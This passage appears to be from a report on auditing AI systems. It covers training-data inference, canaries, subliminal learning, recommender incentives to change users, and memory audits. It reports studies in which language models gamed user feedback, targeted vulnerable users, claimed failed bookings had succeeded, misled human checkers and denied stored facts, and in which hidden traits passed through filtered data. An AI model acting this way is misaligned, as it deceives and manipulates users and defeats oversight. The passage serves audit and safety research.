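Song and Shmatikov applied this idea to individual users in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models* (2019). They first trained their own models, so they knew whose writing was in each model's training data. They then fed a person's texts to these models and recorded how high each model ranked the word the person had actually written next. They trained a classifier to tell from these ranks whether a person's writing was in the training data, and applied it to the model under audit. Rare words helped most, because a model seldom ranks a rare word highly unless the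 word appeared in a similar context in its training data. The method worked with few queries, but they tested it on models far smaller than today's assistants.

*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), by Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, tested a version for language models fine-tuned on users' data. The auditor needs only a few samples of a person's writing, which need not have been in the training data. The test was almost perfect on some datasets. It worked best for people who wrote unusually or contributed much of the data, so it would be least likely to help someone who wrote little and in an ordinary style. These results are more relevant than the poor results for pre-training to assistants that learn from feedback, because those assistants are also existing models trained further on what their users did.

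Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a collection of texts, such as a newspaper's archive. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues combine many measures of how familiar a text is to the model. They use part of the collection and part of a comparison set to learn which measures are informative, then test whether the remaining texts in the two sets differ on those measures. With a p-value threshold of 0.1, they identified the parts of a public dataset that the developers had trained on, with no false positives.

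But the comparison texts must be of the same kind as the suspected ones. A newspaper might use its unpublished drafts, but a model may predict the published articles better merely because they are better written. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating the comparison texts with a language model and correcting for the differences between them and the suspected texts, and it reports few false positives. The result then depends on whether the correction is right, which a company accused of using the newspaper's archive would probably dispute.

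### Planting canaries

An auditor who can act before training can create a fair comparison by planting canaries, which are texts she can look for later. To test whether the company respects opt-outs, she generates 500 pairs of random strings and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which string to enter into a chat from an opted-out test account. She keeps the other string secret and deposits a sealed record of the tosses with a third party. When the company releases its next model, she checks which string in each pair the model assigns a higher probability.

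If the company did not train on the chats, the planted string should win in about half the pairs, or 250. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 11.2. Suppose that the planted string wins in 290. Then:

z = (290 − 250) / 11.2 ≈ 3.6

Luck alone would produce a result at least this high about twice in 10,000 audits. The company almost certainly trained on some of the planted strings, or on something derived from them.

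The calculation works because a coin flip decided which string to plant. A model may score one string as more familiar for many reasons, such as a common syllable. But if neither string reached the training data, the scores cannot depend on the coin flip, so the planted string has exactly a one-in-two chance of scoring as more familiar, regardless of the model or its other training data. If the auditor had chosen which strings to plant, she might have picked the more natural-looking ones without noticing. Zhang and colleagues accept random canaries as sound evidence for this reason, and they also accept extraction.

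The auditor should measure the probabilities from a fresh account, because they might otherwise reflect strings stored in the assistant's notes about her rather than in its weights. Measuring also sends both strings of each pair to the company. If the company trains on test queries, those strings are no longer a fair comparison for later models, so she needs new pairs each time. A positive result also does not show how the company got the strings, since its crawler may have found them on another website that had copied them.

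A company may also discard random strings as junk or remove repeated ones. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) planted invented sequences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Medium-length sequences were not detectable even when repeated 100 times. Long ones repeated 1,000 times were, but a filter for duplicates could remove them.

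More recent designs do better. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025), Panda, Tang and colleagues designed canaries that a small model memorises more readily. They detected 49.6% of the planted canaries, compared with 4.2% for an earlier design, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unplanted ones. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) uses paraphrases instead of strange strings. An author writes several paraphrases of each text, publishes one and keeps the others private, and later compares how familiar they are to the model. The method detected test collections that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of it. An auditor could plant ordinary-looking chat messages in the same way if she chose at random which version to send.

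### Proof from the company's own records

An auditor with inside access can draw 200 opted-out accounts at random and search the training files for their messages, so she may not need to infer anything from the model's behaviour. This check takes little work and is informative, but it relies on the company handing over all the files and on those files being the ones it used.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud address the second problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) with an approach they call "proof of training data". The company keeps a transcript of the training: the data in the order of use, the code, the random seed and copies of the model saved along the way. It commits to the seed in a way that prevents it from later searching for one that fits a false account. A verifier then repeats selected stretches of the training on her own computers and checks that she gets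 nearly the same weights, since small differences between computer chips rule out an exact match.

A model does particularly well on a batch of data just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. If the company claims it used certain data between two saved copies, the later copy should show that advantage. Checking for it can expose a transcript that lists data the company never used. Small amounts of undeclared data are harder to catch, because they may barely change the weights and may fall in a stretch of training that the verifier did not repeat.

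The protocol suits a single long training run better than a system that learns continuously. A company that updates its system every five hours would have to keep a transcript of every update, including data that some users may since have asked it to delete. The verifier must also confirm that the weights she checked are the ones the company uses to respond to users.

### Facts that nobody supplied

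A company may know things about a user that appear nowhere in her data. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tested whether language models could infer personal details from Reddit comments. One example comment mentions waiting for a "hook turn", a junction manoeuvre typical of Melbourne, so the model can guess where the writer lives. Across 520 real profiles, GPT-4's first guess at details such as location, income and sex was right about 85% of the time.

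A membership test for the sentence "she lives in Melbourne" would find nothing, and the company could truthfully say that the user never provided her address, so the auditor has to look for derived data. Inside the company, the auditor can search profiles for fields that users never fill in and trace which model produced them. From outside, the auditor can randomly choose which test accounts mention the hook turn, then request the data the company holds on each account and check whether "Melbourne" appears. If the company withholds derived fields, the auditor has to rely on differences in how it treats the accounts, as audits of personalisation do.

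The EU form is little help here because its section on synthetic data excludes the use of AI models to "clean or enrich" a dataset, for example by adding descriptions to images. A company could plausibly argue that a guessed home town attached to a user's chats is also enrichment and need not be declared.

### Text written by other models

Companies increasingly train models on the output of other models. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed internal and third-party models as sources of synthetic data for Astra. What those models learned from users may therefore affect a new model even if none of the users' messages are in its training data. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that membership tests on a model trained this way can sometimes reveal what was in its teacher's training data.

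Synthetic text may pass on traits of the model that wrote it without containing any signs that an auditor could find by reading it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. They repeated the experiment with a model that they had trained to behave harmfully. Although they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, the copy fine-tuned on the remaining numbers sometimes gave harmful advice in reply to harmless questions.

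The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. If both models start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the output is about. The trait is in the statistical detail of the numbers, which only a closely related model picks up. Cloud and colleagues also asked language models to find the trait in the data, and the models failed.

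The transfer is also fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues report in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) that it depends on a few places where teachers with different traits would choose different words or numbers. Masking those places mostly removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

An inventory should therefore record which model wrote each synthetic dataset and which weights that model started from. OpenAI states that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, which would make this kind of transfer from GPT-5.6 less likely. The unnamed internal models are a bigger gap, because any that started from the same weights as Astra could have passed traits to it through harmless-looking text that got past every filter. To check, the auditor would compare the teacher and student on a range of questions, and ideally train a second student on similar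 text from a teacher without the trait.

### What a negative result proves

If the planted string had won in 254 of the 500 pairs, the auditor would have found no sign that the company trained on opted-out chats. To say how much training on those chats this result rules out, she needs to know how strongly the test responds when a company does train on the planted strings.

She could ask the company to train a copy of the model on canaries from consenting accounts. Suppose the planted string then wins in 58% of pairs. For the opted-out accounts it won in 50.8%, and the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 54.5%. The test makes it unlikely that the company ignored every opt-out, but if the excess over 50% grows in proportion to the share of chats used, the company could still have trained on more than half of the opted-out chats (4.5 / 8 ≈ 56%). Lowering that upper limit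 to a tenth of the chats would take roughly 10,600 pairs, even if the planted string won in exactly half of them.

Without such a trial, a negative result is much weaker evidence that the company did not use the chats. The company may have filtered out the random strings and kept the real conversations around them, or the model may have learned from the chats without memorising any wording. The company may also have used the chats only to train a reward model, which an outsider cannot query. These possibilities do not show that the company used the chats, but the audit report should state whether it found evidence that they were not used or only failed to find evidence that they were.

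A checked training transcript comes closest to proving that a company did not use certain data, because it accounts for the data step by step. It can still miss small additions, and it covers only one run, so the auditor has to check any further training separately.

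## Testing whether the objective rewards changing the user

Training data can show what a system learned from, but not what its objective rewards. A feed scored on how many videos a user finishes can raise its score by finding videos she already likes, or by changing her so that she finishes more of the videos it has. An auditor can find out before launch whether changing the user would raise the score, because the analysis needs only the objective, a description of how the company trains the system, and some assumptions about how users change.

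### When changing a person pays

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the system is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The reward function, which sets the number of points for each action, normally stays the same throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their Dynamic Reward MDP consists of:

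- the possible states of the outside world, *s*
- the user's possible cognitive states, *θ*, which include anything that affects how she judges the system, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods
- the system's possible actions, *a*
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next *s* and *θ* after an action
- a separate reward function, *R_θ*, for each cognitive state.

An action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the user judges it. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob's judgement of each action depends on the state he is in:

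| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose that the objective adds up Bob's judgements as he makes them. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly do this, since each click comes from the person as he is at that moment. The first conspiracy video costs 100 points, and each later one earns 100 because the changed Bob approves. Over *H* steps, the totals are:

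influence: −100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200

doing nothing: 10*H*

Over two steps, influencing Bob earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, influencing him earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, and the gap keeps growing as steps are added. For any *H* above 2, the best policy (the rule by which the system chooses its actions) is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects at the start and nobody designed the system to do it.

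The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which one action permanently changes the user. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it could without it, then changing the user earns more total reward over a long enough horizon, however much reward the system loses at first.

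The calculation cannot show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers, in which an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman called Diana to get off the couch. She resents the first nudge but welcomes the rest once she has more energy. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy feed, based entirely on facts that the model leaves out.

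### Holding a person to his first preferences

An obvious remedy is to learn what the user wants at the start and judge every later step by that standard. If Bob starts in his natural state, this works, and the system never shows him a conspiracy theory.

But suppose that Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company learns his preferences. The best policy is then to keep showing him the videos. If he drifts back to his natural state, he will rate the next video at −100, but the system will still count it as 100 and use it to make him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because Bob the conspiracy theorist will still want the videos.

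Optimising people's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. In another example, Derek's ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An assistant that serves this original ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps him one, and he loses 10 points per step by his own later judgement. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

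Another possible remedy is to shorten the horizon. A system that optimizes only its next reward has no incentive to convert Bob, because doing so loses 100 points immediately and the later gains don't count. Clickbait, however, earns a click immediately and reduces the user's trust in the recommendations later, so a system with a short horizon will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. An auditor should therefore calculate the best policy for several horizons, including the one the company uses.

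### Tracing the reward through a diagram

That calculation requires numbers that a company may not have. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe a test that needs only a causal influence diagram, which shows the system's decision, its reward and the things in between, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. For a feed that earns points for clicks, the important routes are:

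posts → clicks

posts → user's opinions → clicks

The auditor follows the arrows from the decision to the reward. If a route passes through the user's opinions, the objective may contain an "instrumental control incentive", meaning the system could increase its reward by using posts to change those opinions. For example, a more emotional user may click more predictably, so the feed could get more reward by upsetting her. The opinions she held before joining also affect her clicks, but no arrow leads from the posts to them because the feed cannot change the past.

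The test takes a system that already follows a best policy and changes only the user's opinions, to what they would have been after a different choice of posts. If this changes the expected reward under every best policy, the system has an incentive to influence the user's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that some choice of numbers will create the incentive if such a route exists, and that none can otherwise. A route is therefore a reason to investigate further, and if the diagram is correct, the absence of one rules out the incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) connects this to intention. Under its formal definition, a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome helps it earn its reward, so a diagram without a route also rules out deliberate manipulation.

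The diagram also suggests that the company could fix this by training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the feed for the clicks this model predicts. Changing her opinions would then no longer affect the score. But if the company trains the model on clicks from people the feed has already influenced, their changed opinions will raise the predictions and the incentive to change opinions will return. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post on its own. This would be difficult for a company that retrains daily on the previous day's clicks.

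A diagram also doesn't show whether an incentive is strong or negligible, and whoever draws it must know what affects what. The method leaves out side effects, which can change the user even when the system gains nothing by changing her.

### Leaving the user's changes out of the reward

Some things, such as a person's political beliefs, are both hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Few people would trust a company to specify the right political beliefs. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call such things "delicate" and propose training a system so that it has no incentive to control them, by giving it credit only for the effects of its actions that do not come from changing the delicate part.

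A path-specific objective scores an action by the reward it would have earned if the user's preferences had developed under some default action. Suppose that a feed recommends 20 extra baking videos. With the tastes she would have had under the default feed, the user would finish 12 of them. The extra videos strengthen her interest, so she finishes 16. The objective counts only 12, so the feed gets no reward for the four she finished because it changed her tastes.

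The 12 is hard to estimate because nobody observes the user with her old tastes watching the new videos. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally cannot identify such effects beyond a single step, so the company needs a model of how tastes change, and the estimate will be only as good as that model. The company must also choose the default, which affects the estimate just as the choice of baseline affects any measurement of a preference shift.

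Even with perfect estimates, the system may change the user by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are exposed to many competing influences. Carroll and colleagues are less optimistic and point out that the simulated recommender in Farquhar and colleagues' paper was not stable. Their definition of an influence incentive is broader and includes side effects. An objective has such an incentive if every best policy makes the user's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

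### Testing the learning algorithm

A learning algorithm may miss an incentive in its objective, then start to follow it after a change in training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future data, for example by changing its users or driving some of them away.

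The researchers designed "unit tests", named after the small checks that programmers run on a single piece of code. In one, a system repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first always gives a higher immediate reward but lowers the next reward. The researchers train the system to maximize only the immediate reward, so it should always choose the first action. If it learns to choose the second, it has learned to benefit from changing its own future circumstances, which the researchers meant it to ignore.

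Some systems failed after the researchers added an outer loop, which trained several copies side by side and periodically replaced the weakest with copies of the strongest. A copy that gave up some immediate reward did better over the whole period, so the loop favoured it, although no copy had an incentive to plan ahead. Q-learning, a common algorithm, also failed in some cases. The systems passed when the researchers regularly moved the copies between environments, so that if a copy improved its future circumstances, another copy got the benefit.

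A company may have such an outer loop without having designed one. Suppose each version of a feed predicts only the next click, but staff compare versions over three months and keep the one with the most viewing. They might be selecting the version that does most to make its users watch. An auditor should therefore run the unit test on the company's whole process for choosing a version, including the A/B tests.

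### Shifts that need no incentive

A system can pass all these tests and still change its users. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues analysed a simple loop in which a user's interest in an item grows when she clicks on it and shrinks when she sees it and doesn't click. A system that shows her whatever she currently likes best keeps strengthening that interest, even if it optimises only for her immediate response. In their simulations, a more accurate system drove interests to extremes faster. Showing some items at random and steadily adding new ones slowed the process.

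The conclusion assumes that clicks strengthen interest, which may be true for some topics and not others. A person who keeps clicking on baking can also get bored with it.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulated users whose tastes never changed. The recommender kept learning from choices that its earlier recommendations had affected. Users' behaviour became more alike than their tastes justified, and this did not make them better off. An auditor who saw only this convergence might wrongly report that the recommender had made users' preferences more similar.

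These results weaken the case for using short horizons as a safeguard. Looking only one step ahead can remove the incentive to convert Bob, but the update loop still repeats that step thousands of times. An auditor should simulate the loop over many updates even when the diagram shows no incentive.

### Language models trained on simulated users

To find out whether a language model would learn to exploit its users' ratings, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. They started mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and set up four kinds of conversation:

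- **Therapy:** the user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft, and wants approval.
- **Booking:** the assistant's booking tool fails, and the user cannot see this.
- **Advice:** the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- **Politics:** the user asks a question that reveals her views.

Another language model played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and collected new conversations with the retrained model. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

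In the first experiments, all the users gave high ratings to answers they should not have approved. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and theft, claiming failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political views. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

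Most real people do not want a therapist to approve of their drug use, so Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The model received a short profile of each user, like the notes an assistant with memory keeps, and the profiles of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the other 98% suitable advice.

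The model learned to target vulnerable users even without a hint about gullibility. In one follow-up experiment, the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use the colour. In another, the profiles and opening messages did not differ between the groups, so the model could identify vulnerable users only from the rest of the conversation. It made more mistakes, but it still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. Vulnerable users made up half the population in both experiments, so the results do not show that the model could identify a 2% minority from such weak cues.

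### Which mitigations failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data.

They also used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The four versions of this filter they tried often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter let many of these conversations through, although its instructions stated that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline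 ones.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the harmful models and the original. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the differences disappeared, presumably because the benchmark questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. The safety examples improved the models' benchmark scores even though the models were still harmful in therapy conversations.

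Taking a random sample of real conversations is better but may not be enough. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a sample of 100 would miss them all about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). An auditor with inside access could instead take conversations like those in the training data, change only the user's profile and compare the answers. Asking the model to explain its answers is a poor substitute, because when Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

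### From an incentive to an effect on people

The experiment shows that a model can find and use a flaw in its feedback signal, but not that the model changed what anybody prefers. In the therapy conversations, the vulnerable users approved of harmful answers from the start, and each conversation ended after one reply. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from deeper and more lasting changes to a person's values. The advice conversations came closer to showing such a change, because the model was rewarded for getting users to do something they had been unsure about, but they lasted only two turns. In trials with up to ten turns, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further.

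Williams and colleagues admit that some of the set-up was also unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful advice had a good experience. The researchers argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers in some situations, which is a modest assumption.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with real users, which would be expensive and, because it might encourage people's addictions, hard to justify. Williams and colleagues point instead to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human approval and had people check the answers under time pressure. The training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming tasks, but did not make the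 models better at either. This is good evidence that optimising for approval can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. However, the study measured only what people believed about single answers, not what they wanted afterwards.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is the nearest case in a product, but OpenAI published no measurement of whether users' preferences had changed.

For feeds, the evidence comes mainly from simulations. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes one by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple recommender learned to polarise its users without being instructed to. The recommender could benefit from this only because Evans and Kasirzadeh had assumed, based on a 2018 study of people on social media, that users become more polarised when they see opposing political views. Sparr then rewarded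 agents for manipulating users. This can show what a malicious operator might achieve, but it provides little evidence about hidden incentives because he added the incentive deliberately.

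## Measuring from outside how a system adapts to one user

Even if an auditor knows that a system's objective rewards influence over users, she still has to measure how the system adapts to a particular user. Without inside access, she can't see the user's profile, but she can compare what two accounts receive. Suppose the accounts differ only in that one has watched baking videos. If their feeds differ more than the feeds of two identical accounts do, that is evidence that the feed adapts to viewing.

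### Four ways to collect the evidence

A sock puppet is an account that an auditor runs from a script. The script sets the account's age, its location and what it watches, so the auditor can change one trait and keep the rest the same. Sock puppets are therefore the best way to test whether a particular trait or action changes what the system shows the account. They reveal little about how much real people's feeds differ, because real people do not follow scripts.

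Donated data is better for that. Users download the records that a company holds on them, such as a viewing history, and pass them to a researcher. The records can cover years of real use, but they contain only what the company chose to include, and donors may not be typical users. The researcher also can't control the comparison, because a 50-year-old donor and a 20-year-old donor differ in much more than age.

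Volunteers can instead install a browser extension that records what appears on their screens. This method suits an auditor who needs to know what people scrolled past as well as what they clicked. The extension doesn't record what they do in phone apps, and recruiting enough volunteers takes time and money. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this*, explain that researchers began simulating users partly to avoid the time and expense of recruitment.

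An auditor can give an assistant that stores memories the same request twice, once with a certain memory in place and once without. These paired queries are easy to run and show directly whether the memory changes the answer, but not whether the user would want it to.

Chen and colleagues built a tool that lets ordinary people test online advertising for themselves. A language model invents several versions of a person, called personas, that differ mainly in one trait, such as age, and gives each a weekly schedule and a browsing history. The user then sees which advertisements each persona receives. Similar personas received similar advertisements, and very different personas received different ones. But experts who reviewed the personas noticed some stereotyping, which could make the comparison unreliable. If the model gives every older persona a browsing history full of gardening, the advertisements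 may be a response to the gardening rather than to age.

### How much two identical accounts differ

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a video feed adapts to a user's stated age. She sets up accounts A and B with the same age, location, device and script, and account C, which differs only in age. At the same hour, each account receives 100 videos. A and B have 70 videos in common, while C has 45 in common with each of them.

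It would be easy to report that age changed 55% of C's feed. But 30% of the videos differ even between A and B, which have the same age. The feed may include some videos at random, the company may have put the two accounts in different groups of an A/B test, and new videos appear all the time. This background difference is the noise floor, and the auditor has to allow for it:

70 − 45 = 25 percentage points

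Only these 25 points are evidence of adaptation to age.

With three accounts, even the 25 points could be luck. If age made no difference, each account would be equally likely to have the least in common with the other two, so C would be the odd one out a third of the time. The auditor needs more accounts, say ten of each age, with the ages assigned at random. She subtracts the average overlap between accounts of different ages from the average overlap between accounts of the same age. She can then calculate the same difference for a large random sample of the 92,378 ways to split 20 accounts into two groups of ten. If fewer than 1% of these splits produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation.

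She should not treat the 190 possible pairs of accounts as 190 separate pieces of evidence, because one odd account affects 19 of them.

The noise floor also changes during the audit. If A happens to get two more baking videos than B on the first day and its script watches both to the end, the feed will show A more baking on the second day, and the twins' feeds will diverge. The auditor therefore has to run both twins for the whole period. C's feed also responds to what C watches, so by the tenth day the gap between C and the twins includes the effects of C's reactions to its first videos. The first session gives the cleanest measure of the response to age itself.

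### Starting from a real person's history

A script that finishes every baking video is a crude substitute for a person. An auditor can make it more realistic by starting from a real person's viewing history. Two bots first replay the same history, so the platform has the same record of both. From a certain date, one bot keeps copying what the person watched, while the other, called a counterfactual bot, follows a fixed rule, such as always playing the top recommendation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used this design on YouTube in 2024.

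Suppose that after that date, eight in ten of the videos the person watched were about baking, compared with five in ten for the counterfactual bot. The bot's rule was to follow the top recommendation, so the extra three in ten came from her own choices, such as searching for recipes or picking baking videos from further down the list. If the bot's figure had been nine in ten, she would have been watching less baking than the feed promoted. Both conclusions depend on that rule, and a bot that picked recommendations at random might have watched a different share of baking videos. The comparison also covers only what happened after the bots separated, and the feed may already have influenced the history that both replayed.

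A simpler method needs no bots. It uses donated histories to estimate the share of recommendations that a user's past engagement explains. Vombatkere and colleagues did this for TikTok in 2024. An auditor might, for example, count a video as explained if it has the same creator, sound or hashtag as one the user liked earlier. This measure has a noise floor too, because popular hashtags match almost anybody's history. If a user's own history explains 40% of her recommendations and a stranger's history explains 12%, only the 28-point difference is evidence of adaptation.

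### Advertising to minors on TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know are minors. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) used sock puppets to test whether TikTok complies. They paired accounts with the same gender, interest and location in Germany, giving one an age of 16 or 17 and the other an age of 20 or 21. They kept the age gap small so that any difference would reflect legal status rather than generational tastes.

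Each account spent a day searching for beauty, fitness or gaming and watching, liking and saving videos about that topic to establish an interest in it. Then, for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, both accounts in each pair scrolled through their feeds at the same time. The script watched, liked and saved each video whose description a language model judged to match the account's interest, and skipped the rest. The six accounts received 7,095 videos, and a second model classified 1,346 of them as commercial.

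The Act counts a video as an advertisement only if somebody pays the platform to promote it. An influencer's paid promotion or a brand's own post falls outside the definition, whether or not it is labelled. Solarova and colleagues therefore analysed advertisements under the Act separately from other commercial videos. For each account, they calculated the share of commercial videos that matched its interest. They compared this with the share on that topic among accounts of the same age with other interests.

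| Account | Paid advertisements that matched | Baseline | Other commercial videos that matched | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 5% (1 of 21) | 29% | 92% (136 of 148) | 6% |
| Beauty, 21 | 33% (2 of 6) | 17% | 64% (154 of 240) | 4% |
| Fitness, 17 | None received | 4% | 89% (40 of 45) | 5% |
| Fitness, 20 | 19% (58 of 301) | 9% | 92% (214 of 233) | 25% |
| Gaming, 16 | 43% (3 of 7) | 10% | 93% (41 of 44) | 0% |
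| Gaming, 21 | 24% (49 of 208) | 9% | 88% (82 of 93) | 1% |

For commercial videos outside the Act's definition, the gaps were 84 to 93 points for minors and 60 to 87 points for adults. Classification errors could hardly explain the minors' gaps, since the model identified the advertisement type correctly in about nine out of ten videos that the researchers checked by hand. Most of these commercial videos had no label, and the feed probably treated them like any other video, so an account that liked everything about beauty got more beauty videos, including promotional ones.

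Solarova and colleagues also conclude that TikTok complies with the ban on profiled advertisements, but the evidence is much weaker. The three minors' accounts received 28 paid advertisements in total. Three of the seven shown to the gaming account matched its interest, which the researchers rightly consider too few to interpret. In two of the three pairs, the minor received far fewer paid advertisements than the adult. This suggests that TikTok limits how much paid advertising minors see, but it is little evidence of how TikTok selects the advertisements it does show them.

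The audit used only one account for each combination of age and interest. Its significance tests treat every advertisement as independent, although one liked video can affect many later advertisements. These limitations hardly matter for a gap of 90 points, but they matter more for the 10-point gap in the paid advertisements shown to the adult fitness account, which might not have appeared with a second account with the same settings.

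### Finding out what an assistant remembers

An auditor can find out what an assistant stores about a user by telling it invented facts and asking about them later. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did this in *FORGETMENOT*, using free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with about 83 personal attributes each, on topics such as health, money and family, and chose unusual values that the assistant would be unlikely to guess. The invented people mentioned these facts while making ordinary requests and never asked the assistant to remember anything.

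The researchers then deleted the chats, left the saved memory in place, and looked for the facts in three ways. They opened the page that shows users their memories, asked "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute directly. On average, the direct questions recovered 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory page showed. The gap was 35 points for Copilot, 31 for ChatGPT, 30 for Gemini, 10 for Replika and zero for Claude. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the facts on a memory page, so their gaps are the full share of attributes that the direct questions recovered.

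An assistant's denial is weak evidence that it has not stored something. Copilot, for example, denied knowing one persona's date of birth when asked directly, but gave it in reply to a differently worded request. How the user supplies facts can also affect how much an assistant stores. Some assistants stored considerably more when the facts were in text that the user pasted in for editing and the text included wording like a request to remember.

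Jarin and colleagues also deleted both the chats and the saved memory, then waited 48 hours. When asked directly, ChatGPT still gave the planted fact in 27% of its answers, Copilot in 24% and Replika in 13%, but Claude and Gemini did so in less than 1%. Deletion may still have been in progress for some of these facts. Others, such as relationship status, have so few possible values that an assistant could sometimes guess right. An auditor who repeats the test should therefore put the same questions to a new account that never received the facts, and use the rate of correct answers there as the noise floor.

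An assistant that can't produce a fact may never have stored it, or may have stored it and failed to find it, and an outsider cannot tell which. In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the two by testing four memory systems that they ran themselves, which let them read everything in the store. They simulated 50 users, each with 31 hidden facts about their skills, knowledge, past experiences, character and how they like to be helped. For each fact, the user asked for help with a task that did not mention the fact but gave her a reason to reveal it. Afterwards, a language model tried to reconstruct every fact from the store, and another scored the result from 0 to 1.

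The assistants completed about 99.9% of the tasks, but an assistant with no memory did just as well, so an auditor who measured only whether users got the help they wanted would have learned nothing about memory. With access to the whole store, the model scored 0.61 to 0.62 for three of the systems. The fourth system's store was too long for the model to read at once. When the model could see only the five entries that each system's own search returned, it scored 0.47 to 0.54 across all four. Past experiences were the hardest to recover this way, at 0.23 to 0.35, while users' preferences about how to be helped scored at least 0.72. An assistant's reply to a given question may therefore leave out much of what it has stored, and audits like that of Jarin and colleagues probably underestimate how much the companies keep.

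### Comparing answers with and without a memory

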